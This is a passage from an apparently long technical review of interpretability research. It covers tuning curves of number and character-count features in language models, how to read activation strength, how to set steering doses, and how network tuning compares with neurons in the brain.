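The paper's discussion states that this selection finds bell-shaped neurons in every model, but its table shows none among the best 30 neurons in six of the 17 models (the five larger Qwen models and the larger Gemma). The claim rests on a wider pool of "well-tuned" units, among which the paper reports hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons. It doesn't give the cut-off for "well-tuned" or a count for each model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a thousand bell-shaped ones would be about 0.2% of them. Applying the same rule after shuffling the numbers would show how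 many curves pass by chance.

So bells probably exist in every model, but in some models none of the neurons that follow number most closely are bells. The share of bells grows with model size in the Llama family but falls to zero in Qwen. Training stage may partly explain the difference between families, because all seven Qwen models were trained only to predict text, while nine of the other ten were also trained to follow instructions. It can't be the whole explanation, because the paper also lists the larger Phi model as a base model, and 27% of that model's best neurons are bells. The largest models ran at reduced numerical precision, which could also matter, but one Qwen model gave the same result at both precisions.

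### What the rule counts as a bell

Fitting a parabola can test for many curve shapes, but it favors some over others. The table shows the results of applying the rule to five exact curves over the numbers 1 to 40.

| Curve | R² of line | R² of parabola | Peak of parabola | Bell by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, ln n | 0.83 | 0.95 | 34 | No |
| Saturating, n / (n + 5) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 31 | Yes |
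| Bell at 18, width 6 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 19 | Yes |
| Bell at 18, width 2 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 19 | Yes |
| 1 for 13 to 19, otherwise 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 18 | Yes |

The saturating curve passes the test even though it never falls. A parabola has no plateau, so to fit the steep rise and the flat stretch after it, the parabola has to peak and then fall. Its peak is at 31, inside the permitted range. The logarithm fails only because its gain in R², 0.12, is slightly below the threshold. Some of the neurons in the bell column may therefore be saturating units, a serious possibility in models with such strongly compressed number lines.

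Ranking the neurons by the parabola's fit, however, makes those with narrow bell curves less likely to be selected. A perfectly tuned neuron with a width of 2 scores only 0.24, so it has little chance of reaching the top 30. A neuron that prefers 2 or 3, as many number neurons in monkeys do, also doesn't count as a bell, because its curve mostly falls over this range.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact share of bell-shaped curves depends on the threshold, and they rely only on the finding that a linear ranking hides these curves. That finding is secure, because a linear ranking would hide them in any model that had them. A more direct way to estimate the share would be to count the neurons whose measured activation falls clearly after its highest point. At least one neuron they plot, in Llama-3.1-8B, seems to do this. It peaks near 18, and its curve is nearly the same when the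 numbers are spelled out.

### Digits and words

Wu and colleagues tested whether neurons respond to magnitude or to symbols. For every neuron whose tuning curve for digits they had classed as bell-shaped, they correlated that curve with the neuron's tuning curve for number words. A low correlation suggests that the neuron detects particular digits.

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70, and 73 to 83% of the bells had a correlation above 0.5. These averages cover all well-tuned bells rather than the best 30, so the table has a value even for models with 0% bells. In Qwen, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, and most were below 0.55. Many of Qwen's bells therefore seem to depend on the symbols.

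Randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so a correlation of 0.6 should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. The margin is large in Phi but modest in the smaller Mistral model. The baseline is probably high because digits and number words share features other than magnitude, such as small numbers being common in both and numbers above 20 having two parts in both ("2" and "1", "twenty" and "one").

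A neuron that responded to the teens as a group would also pass this test. The numerals from 13 to 19 all begin with 1, the corresponding words all end in "-teen", and a unit that responded to that group in both formats would have the same curve for each. By the rule above, that curve would be a bell with a peak at 18. The unit would capture something that digits and words have in common, but its response wouldn't distinguish 14 from 18. Wu and colleagues suggest using non-symbolic stimuli to separate magnitude from symbols more fully. In text, such a stimulus could be a list of n items with no written numbers.

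### The best position for each number

Wu and colleagues also present a theoretical argument for expecting ramps. They treat the model's whole representation of a number n as one coordinate, φ(n), which runs from 0 to 1, and assume that later computation reads it with noise of fixed size σ. Neighbouring numbers are easier to tell apart where the coordinate changes faster, so the number of distinguishable levels near n is proportional to the slope φ′(n) divided by σ.

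The line has a fixed length, so a model that spreads out the numbers near 10 has less room for the numbers near 500. If numbers occur in text with frequency p(n), the model should maximise

∫ p(n) log(φ′(n) / σ) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

A little extra slope at n improves the total by p(n) / φ′(n), because the derivative of log x is 1/x. At the optimum this ratio must be the same for every n. Otherwise, the model could improve by moving some length from a number where the ratio is low to one where it is high. The slope is therefore proportional to the frequency. Since both add up to 1, they are equal, and

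φ(n) = F(n)

where F(n) is the cumulative frequency, the share of all number mentions that are no larger than n.

If frequency falls as 1/n up to some largest number N, the sum is φ(n) = ln n / ln N, a logarithmic number line. With N = 1,000, the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 each take up a third of the line. The smallest detectable difference is σ / φ′(n) = σ n ln N, which grows in proportion to n, in line with Weber's law.

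Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers up to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency falls as 1 / n^0.77. Putting this into the formula gives a coordinate that grows with n^0.23, and the three ranges now take up about 18%, 30% and 51% of the line. The spacing he measured in the models is closer to a pure logarithm, with an exponent of about 0.01 rather than 0.23, so the models compress large numbers more than the formula predicts. Cacioli considers the logarithm a good approximation for any frequency exponent from 0.5 to 1.5, but at 0.5 the formula gives a square root.

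The result also depends on what the model is assumed to optimise. If it minimised the average squared error instead, the same reasoning would give a slope proportional to the cube root of p(n), because the error at n is proportional to 1 / φ′(n)². With a frequency of 1/n, the coordinate would then grow as n^(2/3), which is much less compressed. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and nobody has shown that this is equivalent to either goal for numbers.

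As Cacioli points out, the evidence so far is only a correlation between the many small numbers in the training text and the models' compressed number lines. Training two models on texts with different number frequencies would test whether those frequencies cause the compression.

### Why this doesn't fix the shape of a neuron

Wu and colleagues conclude, for the idealised line only, that a bell-shaped code would be worse than a monotonic one. Their argument is partly circular because it uses log φ′(n), which is defined only where φ rises. They therefore compare rising lines with each other, not with a bell-shaped code.

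*Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) derives how noisy neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves can transmit the most information, given a fixed number of cells and a fixed total firing rate. The density of preferred values should be proportional to the frequency of each value, and the width of each bell should be inversely proportional to that frequency. If frequency falls as 1/n, the bells widen in proportion to n and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, much like those of number neurons in monkeys.

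The same statistics can therefore lead to a single logarithmic ramp or a population of bell-shaped curves, and both produce Weber's law. The earlier paper *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) extends the approach to populations of saturating curves that divide the range between them. It also finds that the optimum depends on the goal. For populations of bell-shaped curves, maximising information makes the density of neurons proportional to frequency, while minimising squared errors makes it proportional to the square root of frequency.

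The theory determines how finely a population should resolve each number. To derive the individual curves, Ganguli and Simoncelli assume that all of them are stretched copies of one shape. They note that the problem has no unique solution without this assumption.

Brains might favor bell-shaped curves over saturating ones to save energy, because bell-shaped curves keep fewer neurons active when the stimulus is large. A language model's energy use doesn't depend on the number of active neurons in this way, so it needn't favor them for the same reason. The theory also doesn't explain why Llama would have more bell-shaped curves than Qwen, unless their training texts contain very different mixtures of numbers.

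### Counting characters

No token states how many characters have passed since the last line break, so Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer this count. The ten features with bell-shaped response curves that Gurnee and colleagues found for the count therefore can't be detectors for a digit or a word.

The researchers noticed two such features while tracing how the model decides to break a line before the word "aluminum". To find the others, they averaged the activation of every feature in a dictionary of 10 million at each character count and looked for averages that varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Averaging over many texts may have broadened the bell-shaped curves. But probes trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about 5 characters, which suggests that the model's estimate is itself imprecise. The probes' response curves also widen as the count grows,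 so the dictionary didn't introduce the widening.

The count comes from attention heads in the first two layers. Each token's vector contains information about the token's length. A head attends to the previous line break and in effect multiplies the number of tokens since then by about four, the average number of characters in a token. It then corrects the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curved path that produces the bell-shaped tuning curves appears only when the outputs of several heads are added together. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

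When the researchers deleted the dimensions that carry the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The model therefore uses this code mainly to predict line breaks, the task in which they found it.

They also stopped the model from predicting a line break by inserting the string "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks the start of a section, and the text after it begins a new line of code. Heads that normally look back to the last line break attended to the "@@". Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly code symbols or other separators. In ordinary prose, "characters since the last line break" is a good label for the horizontal axis of these tuning curves, but the "@@" result shows that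 the heads measure from whatever they treat as the start of the line.

In T-Tech's replication on open models, the 20 features that varied most with position in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma-2-9B had preferred positions that covered almost the whole line. GPT-2 had less regular curves and put line breaks in the right place only 12 to 20% of the time. But T-Tech wrapped all its texts at 150 characters, so a feature that peaks 62 characters after the last break also peaks about 88 characters before the next one, and the curve can't show which distance the feature follows. Gurnee and colleagues could distinguish the two distances because they used line widths from 15 to 150 characters.

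### Are these features like place cells?

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells on a straight track. They compare a separate set of features, which respond to the distance from the end of the line, to boundary cells, which fire when the animal is a set distance from a wall. They add that the analogies aren't perfect.

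Haiku's bell-shaped tuning curves widen in a different pattern from those of place cells. According to *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, the areas in which place cells fire are small and densely packed near the walls of a box and become larger and sparser towards its centre. A similar code for position in a line of text would have narrow curves near both ends of the line. Haiku's curves are narrow only near the start and keep widening along the line.

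*Neural Dynamics Indicate Parallel Integration of Environmental and Self-Motion Information* describes another test, in which rats ran along a track that Gothard and colleagues shortened in steps. Cells that fired near either end kept firing at the same distance from that end. The firing areas of cells in the middle shrank, and on the shortest track those cells didn't fire. Where a place cell fires can therefore depend on both ends of the track. In Haiku, one set of features responds to the distance from the start of the line and another to the distance to its end, although some of the counting features also vary with line width.

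The reason for the widening may differ too. Small counts are more common in text because only long lines reach the large ones, so Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory would predict wider tuning curves for larger counts. In the place-cell recordings, by contrast, the time that the animals spent in each area couldn't explain why the cells were denser near the walls. Haiku's curves may also widen because errors accumulate as the model adds up token lengths along the line. Haiku's features are more like the number neurons of monkeys, whose curves also widen steadily from small numbers to large ones, than like place cells.

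## Does a stronger activation mean more of the concept?

Unlike numbers, anger, gratitude and praise have no scale of their own, and researchers sometimes use the size of an activation as a substitute. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), for example, gives an AI agent tools for interpreting activations. To measure sentiment, the agent averages the activations for a few positive sentences, subtracts the average for matching negative ones, and uses the difference as a direction. It then projects the activation in question onto that direction. Following its instructions, the agent interprets the sign of the result as whether the text leans positive or negative, and the magnitude as "how strongly" it leans.

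A larger activation of an anger feature might mean that the anger is more intense, that the text contains better evidence that someone is angry, or that anger matters more for predicting the next word.

### Amount, confidence or relevance

How an anger feature responds to "She was perhaps furious" and "She was certainly a little annoyed" depends on what its activation measures. If activation measures the amount of anger, the feature responds more to the first sentence, because fury is more intense than annoyance. If it measures confidence that anger is present, the feature responds more to the second, because the anger is certain. If it measures relevance, the response depends on what comes next, and the two sentences should produce similar activations when the same words follow both.

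This pair is flawed because someone who is perhaps furious is probably at least annoyed, so the first sentence may also be good evidence of some anger. The sentence "She was either furious or perfectly calm" avoids this problem. The table gives fury an intensity of 9 and slight annoyance a 2, and treats fury and calm as equally likely in the third text.

| Text up to the point of measurement | Average intensity | Probability of any anger | Does the next word depend on anger? |
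|---|---|---|---|
| She was certainly furious. Her mood was | 9 | 100% | Yes |
| She was certainly a little annoyed. Her mood was | 2 | 100% | Yes |
| She was either furious or perfectly calm. Her mood was | 4.5 | 50% | Yes |
| She was certainly furious. Her shoe size was | 9 | 100% | No |

A feature that measures amount should respond least to the slightly annoyed woman. One that measures confidence should respond least to the woman who may be calm, and one that measures relevance should respond least to the text that turns to shoe sizes. All four texts end in the same word, so an activation recorded there can't be a direct response to the token "furious". The experimenter should also include several wordings of each text, as well as "She was not at all furious", which contains the strong word but describes no anger.

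In ordinary text, amount, confidence and relevance tend to rise together. Furious people usually show clearer signs of anger than annoyed ones, and a writer who mentions fury often goes on to write about it. Even a feature that measures only amount gives an observer more confidence as it rises. Suppose its activation a averages 2 for angry texts and 0 for calm ones, varies normally with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the groups are equally common. Dividing one normal curve by the other gives the odds that a text is angry:

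P(angry) / P(calm) = exp[−½ (a − 2)²] / exp[−½ a²] = exp[2(a − 1)]

At activations of 1, 2 and 3, the probability of anger is 50%, 88% and 98%. A correlation between activation and people's ratings of intensity is therefore weak evidence that activation measures the amount of anger, unless the researchers also collect ratings of certainty and compare texts that people are equally certain are angry.

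*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) distinguishes strength from confidence in this way. It describes a classifier's output, such as "positive, 0.66", as a pseudo-confidence score that reflects how much higher the network scores one label than another. It measures strength by projecting each sentence onto a sentiment direction instead. But a linear classifier also computes a projection, which it then converts into a probability. Omitting the conversion helps separate texts that would all score close to 100%, but it doesn't turn a measure of confidence into a measure of amount. In the example above, the activation a and the probability of anger rank the texts identically.

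### What weak activations respond to

The standard way of presenting sparse autoencoder features centres on the texts that activate a feature most, so it has the limits of any list of top inputs. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) traces this approach to two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues and the other by Bricken and colleagues.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) split the full scale of each unit's activations in image networks into ranges and searched for the concepts behind each one. A manual check of 128 randomly chosen units found that about 15% responded to related concepts in every range. The other 85% or so responded to unrelated concepts, compared with 31% in an earlier study by Mu and Andreas that covered only the highest activations. Some ranges had no specific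 concept. So for most of these units, half the maximum activation doesn't indicate half as much of the concept. The curve detector 3b:379 looks like one of the minority that respond to related concepts throughout, since its weaker activations came mainly from imperfect curves.

Sparse autoencoder features can also respond to different concepts at different activation levels, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to separate unrelated concepts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a network that sorts news stories. The feature activates most strongly on words such as "weapons" and "bombs" in passages about nuclear arms, and less strongly on "troops", "attack" and "threat". The amount reading fits badly, because troops are not a small amount of nuclear weapons. The confidence reading fits better, because a story about troops is more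 likely than most to concern nuclear weapons. The feature might also represent something broader, such as military danger, of which nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Its activation could then be an amount of that broader concept, and the label taken from the top examples would be too narrow.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report that many sparse autoencoder features make sense only at high activations. To remove the lower levels, they trained autoencoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. These features were easier to interpret, but the autoencoders reproduced the original activations less accurately. A feature's strength therefore carries information that the model's later layers could use, though people can't always interpret it. The binary autoencoders also had more features that are active extremely often and have no clear meaning.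 After the researchers adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features are active, ordinary autoencoders did slightly better than binary ones, so the case for discarding strength is not settled.

For some purposes, it is enough to know whether a feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) identified the language of a text by counting how often features specific to each language were active, ignoring how strongly. The results were comparable to those of fastText, a standard tool for the task. A text is normally in one language or another, so there may be few differences of degree for activation strength to reflect.

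### Different concepts in different ranges

A more radical proposal is that one neuron represents several concepts, each in its own range of activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons while language models processed labelled texts, including news stories on world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Each neuron's activations for a given topic were approximately normally distributed. In the neurons that responded most, the average activation differed between topics, and the topics' distributions overlapped less than in other neurons.

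They then read the stories at different points of a distribution. Neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B mainly responds to science and technology. Stories near the average for that topic concern microprocessors and similar subjects. Those near the upper end mix technology with business, as in a story about subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end mix it with sport or world affairs. The technology stories that activate this neuron most strongly are therefore not the most technological ones. For neuron 2587, the stories in the middle concern business and those at the top concern technology. However, the researchers published only three examples per level and selected which neurons to show.

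Haider and colleagues tested whether the ranges matter by setting a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for a chosen topic. They compared this with setting the activation to zero on every input. Both methods should destroy the model's ability to recognise the chosen topic, but the range method should do less damage to its ability to recognise other topics.

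| Model, news stories | Fall in accuracy, chosen topic | Fall in accuracy, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, whole neurons | 87 points | 16 points |
| GPT-2, ranges only | 85 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, whole neurons | 93 points | 66 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ranges only | 94 points | 48 points |

The ranges help, but 48 points is a large loss for topics that the researchers were trying not to affect. The loss is partly due to the width of the ranges. If two topics have normal distributions with averages two standard deviations apart, the range within 2.5 standard deviations of one average also contains 69% of the other topic's activations. If the averages are three standard deviations apart, it contains 31%.

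The bell-shaped distributions are weak evidence that neurons encode concepts in separate ranges of activation. A neuron that adds up many small influences will have roughly normal activations for any group of texts, and the average will differ between groups whenever some of those influences differ. A later layer that multiplies the neuron's activation by a single weight uses the whole scale as one quantity. It would need several units to respond only to a middle range, as with the bumps built from ramps in the section on curve shapes.

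### Where emotion directions peak

If activation measured the amount of an emotion at each point in a text, the strongest activations should fall on emotional words. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this in Gemma 2 27B, a model trained only to predict text. For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell averaged the model's activations over stories about that emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and corrected for patterns that also occur in neutral text. This gave one direction per emotion. Hollowell then projected the activations for 47,274 other documents, about 25 million tokens, onto each direction and found the token with the largest projection.

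For 90 of the 171 directions (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a grammatical word such as "the". This count is a minimum, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words were related to the emotion. The top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised" included a patent for a combustion engine.

In one comparison, 200 random directions peaked on such tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions. The emotion directions are therefore modestly more likely than random ones to peak on a meaningful word. This difference is less certain than a sample of 171 emotion directions would suggest, because many of them share their peaks. For example, eight of the ten directions in the joy family have exactly the same strongest token.

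Among the top 20 documents for each emotion, 148 in total contained the name of the emotion, but the activation peaked on that word in only nine. For 36 emotions, the peak was on the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a collection of chats. The model may gather information about a person at the name, as earlier work has found for sentiment, or the unusual placeholder may produce large activations for unrelated reasons.

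Whole passages were more informative. Every direction's average activation was higher on stories about its emotion than on ordinary text, typically by about two standard deviations of the ordinary text. Hollowell built the directions from those same stories, so a high average is partly guaranteed, but the size of the gap indicates that the signal stands out from normal variation. The top passages also mostly matched the emotion. Activation averaged over a passage may therefore reflect its emotional content even though the single strongest token often doesn't.

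### Human judgements of intensity

Adjectives allow a cleaner test of amount because "good", "great", "wonderful" and "awesome" all mean that something is good but differ in degree. *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020) treats intensity as a direction in BERT, an early language model. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) applies the method to later models. It derives an intensity direction from one set of adjectives and ranks those in another set by how closely their activations align with it.

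The method measures alignment by the angle between the two vectors, so doubling an activation doesn't change the score. It also looks for a direction for intensity rather than for "good". A model could use one direction for whether something is good and another for how good it is. A correct ranking would then show that the layer contains information about how good something is, but a "good" feature could still activate almost equally for "good" and "awesome".

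Researchers can also vary intensity by asking a model for it. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) told language models to think about a concept and measured how strongly their activations represented it. Among three models of similar size, changing the instruction to "think intensely" strengthened the representation in GLM 4.7 Flash, had no clear effect in Gemma 3 27B, and weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral may have failed to follow the instruction, or the measure may not track intensity in that model.

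### Units for a steering dose

In steering experiments, the dose is the strength of the added feature, so the horizontal axis needs a unit.

Raw activation units aren't comparable across models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the activation vector at the layers they steered and found it was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector of length 35 therefore changes the activations by about 2% of their average length in Qwen, 5% in Gemma and 100% in Llama.

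Wu and colleagues, whose number experiment appears in the previous section, showed how this can produce a false trend. They built a direction for a concept such as Paris by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the city. This vector was 12% to 27% as long as the activation it was added to, depending on the Qwen3 model, and the percentage had no regular relation to model size. When they ignored these differences, steering seemed to become steadily more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

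That result depended on three choices: the raw units, a score based on a single output token, and the same layer and strength in every model. Wu and colleagues report that correcting any one of these removes the trend. This is slightly overstated, because with only the score corrected, the estimated effect still grew by 0.22 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.62. In their main corrected analysis it grew by 0.31, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Larger models may well be easier to steer, but the original measurements couldn't establish that.

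To address this, they express the dose as a fraction c of the activation's length, and they use some concepts to choose the layer and strength before testing others. A concept, such as Paris, passed if its direction raised the probability of its own words relative to those of a paired concept, such as Tokyo, the paired concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither.

| Qwen3 model size (billions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
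|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that passed, fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts that passed, layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal fractions don't guarantee equal effects, because a model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. Andrylie and colleagues instead measure the dose as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on real text, so a dose of 1 adds as much of the feature as the most extreme natural example contains. Unlike a fraction of the activation's length, this unit shows when an experiment has left the range that the model encounters in practice.

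### Why more steering can have less effect

Wu and colleagues tested doses from 0 to 8 times the activation's length. The effect on the target words rose to a peak at a low or intermediate dose and then fell, forming an inverted U. They attribute the fall to damage to the model's output in general.

The normalisation layers described in the section on contrast help explain this. If the added direction is at right angles to the original activation and a layer rescales their sum to length 1, the added direction ends up with length c / √(1 + c²) and the original activation with length 1 / √(1 + c²).

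| Dose c | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added direction | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Original activation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Raising the dose from 2 to 8 hardly increases the share of the added direction, but it removes nearly three-quarters of what remained of the original activation, which the model needs to continue the sentence. The inverted U therefore doesn't mean that the direction represents a moderate amount of Paris, as a bell-shaped tuning curve might suggest.

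Changing single neurons was a poor way to steer the model. The most selective neurons kept a d′ of about 2 on held-out data, which is still useful for detection. If the responses were normally distributed, a threshold midway between the two averages would classify about 84% of inputs correctly. But when Wu and colleagues fixed such a neuron at a chosen value, the model's output deteriorated and did not shift toward the concept. Adding the Paris direction, which spans many neurons, made the model include the Eiffel Tower in a neutral story while its writing stayed fluent.

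### A dose of gratitude

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) compares steering with a standard method from psychology. To make people feel grateful, experimenters ask them to write about an occasion when someone helped them, then ask a few questions, called a manipulation check, to find out whether it worked. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play 100 people described in a survey dataset (the "digital twins" of the title). In one condition, the model wrote about gratitude before answering the questions. In others, Fan skipped the writing and added a gratitude direction at strengths of 1.8, 2.5, 3.2 or 3.9. A parallel experiment used the feeling of lacking control.

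The manipulation check changed steadily with steering strength in both experiments. Reported gratitude rose and reported control fell, so a general tendency to give higher ratings can't explain both curves. In the gratitude experiment, steering at a strength of about 2.7 had the same effect as the writing task. In the experiment that measured reported control, even the lowest strength had a larger effect than the writing task.

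Other measures followed different curves. Fan also asked about elevation, an uplifted feeling closely related to gratitude. A strength of 1.8 produced about as much elevation as the writing task. A strength of 2.5 produced more elevation than the task but still less reported gratitude, so no single dose reproduced both effects. Measures only distantly related to the target feeling, such as the desire for predictability, changed inconsistently across doses.

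The model also became less able to answer. At the highest strength, only 72% of the responses in the gratitude experiment and 77% in the other were usable, and the averages at that strength include only those responses. If the usable 72% averaged 6 on the seven-point scale but the rest would have averaged 3, the average across all responses would be about 5.2. A steadily rising curve can therefore hide a growing failure to answer unless the researcher also plots the share of usable responses.

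Skipping the writing changed the answers even without steering. In the lack-of-control experiment, skipping it raised reported fatigue as much as writing about a loss of control did. Fan could separate this effect from that of the added direction only because one condition had neither the writing nor the added direction.

### When the label fails at another dose

The usual check on a feature's label is to steer with the feature at one typical strength and see whether the output matches the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue for a grid of tests instead. They vary the strength across a wide range and compare interventions that use one feature, several features together, and random directions.

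One feature of Qwen3-1.7B is most active in texts where the model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature at a strength of +1,000 reduced the share to zero, but it should have stayed high if adding the feature simply added more of the concept. At +500, the model spoke as a contemplative philosopher instead of giving disclaimers, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result at −200, where the model began to speak as a collective "we".

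Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this a *mode switch*, a curve that changes direction while the text stays coherent. They compare it with two other Qwen features. The effect of one changed in only one direction as strength increased. The other seemed to follow an inverted U, but only because the text was breaking down. A single test at a typical strength can't distinguish the three features.

Breakdowns in the text were difficult to detect. The usual automatic checks, which look for loops and abnormal length, flagged no degenerate text at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. When the researchers added a measure of word variety and screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features, they found no further coherent switches. They don't conclude that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style began to change.

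A feature's effect also depends on other features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features related to philosophy, wonder and AI disclaimers that they could suppress one at a time without harming unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing all three together replaced the recipe's ingredients with placeholders. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 after changing the activations by the same amount in random directions. A dose-response curve for one feature therefore applies only while the other features stay at their usual levels.

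### From graded responses to graded effects

A feature can have a graded tuning curve without having a graded steering curve. Suppose a unit's activation a rises in exact proportion to the severity of a symptom, and consider three things that later layers might compute from it:

| Severity, and activation a | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − 12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the word "urgent", with log-odds of 2(a − 6) | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
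| ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 5) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The same graded activation can have no effect, act almost like a switch, or produce an inverted-U response. Steering could also push the first unit's activation above 12, giving it an effect it never has on real text.

Trained models can have this gap between what an activation indicates and what it affects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components contribute to a probe for a concept and which contribute to the model's output. In four tests, switching off components that fed only the probe changed the output in 0%, 25%, 0% and 0% of cases, although it lowered the probe's score in all but the last test. Switching off components that fed only the output changed the output every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged. The paper also cites work by Arad and colleagues, who found that features that score well at detecting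 an input rarely score well at changing the output.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models carry information about sentiment and whether the models use it. A simple classifier using the projections onto eight such directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. The researchers then removed part of the activation along those directions. This lowered the models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing an equally large part along random directions. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The models may hold the same information in other directions. The losses may also understate how much the models use the emotion directions, because matching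 the size of the random changes can mean removing only part of the activation along them.

A researcher can connect the two curves by using naturally occurring activation values as doses. For the symptom, they would record the feature's activation on mild, moderate and severe versions of a text, then insert each value into the mild version and measure the output. If the output tracks the severity of the text each value came from, the model uses the activation as an amount, at least in that context. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

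## How closely does tuning in networks match tuning in brains?

In 1988, David Zipser and Richard Andersen published an early comparison between the hidden units of a trained network and neurons recorded in area 7a of the monkey's parietal cortex. This region helps an animal work out where things are. Each neuron responds most strongly to light on a particular part of the retina, and turning the eyes scales the response up or down without changing which part that is. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *gain field*.

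In *A back-propagation programmed network that simulates response properties of a subset of posterior parietal neurons*, Zipser and Andersen trained a network with one hidden layer to compute a spot's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the direction of gaze. If the eyes point 10° to the right and the spot is 5° to the left of the point of gaze, the correct output is 5° to the right. The training targets didn't specify how the hidden units should respond, but these units developed gain fields much like those of the parietal neurons.

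Part of the resemblance may come from the design of the units. Each one applies a logistic function to the sum of its inputs, and the lower part of that function is almost exponential. Since e^(a + b) = eᵃ × eᵇ, adding a gaze signal there nearly multiplies the visual response. Suppose a unit has a constant of −4, the spot adds 2, and turning the eyes adds 1. The spot then raises the activation by 0.10 before the eyes turn and by 0.22 after. Many sets of weights that mix the two inputs would produce some gain modulation, so this kind of comparison needs a network with random weights as a control.

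### Three ways to compare

The most direct method is to show the same stimuli to the network and the animal and compare their responses. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels, 2018) used one set of abstract shapes to compare network units, macaque neurons and human judgements of similarity. The results apply only to the stimuli tested, so two curves that match for drawn shapes may differ for photographs. A network also has thousands of units to choose from, so the best match to any neuron needs checking on held-out stimuli.

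Researchers can instead compare distributions of tuning properties. They might measure the width of the orientation curve for every unit in a layer and compare the histogram with one from existing neural recordings. This doesn't require pairing units with neurons or running new experiments. But separate histograms don't show which properties occur together in the same neuron or unit. Suppose half of the neurons in a brain area have narrow orientation tuning and a low C50, and the other half have broad tuning and a high C50. A network with the same values but the opposite pairing would match both histograms exactly, although no unit would resemble any neuron.

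Researchers also compare networks with brains by predicting a neuron's recorded responses from a layer's activations. They find the weighted sum of activations that best fits the neuron's responses to some images, then correlate the predictions with its responses to other images. The weighted sum can have a tuning curve that no unit in the layer has. Subtracting ramps from one another produces a bump, as described in the section on curve shapes, so a layer whose units all have ramp-shaped tuning curves can predict the responses of a neuron with a bell-shaped one. A high correlation therefore means that the layer holds the information behind the neuron's response in an easily readable form, but not that any unit responds as the neuron does.

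### Shape tuning in AlexNet and V4

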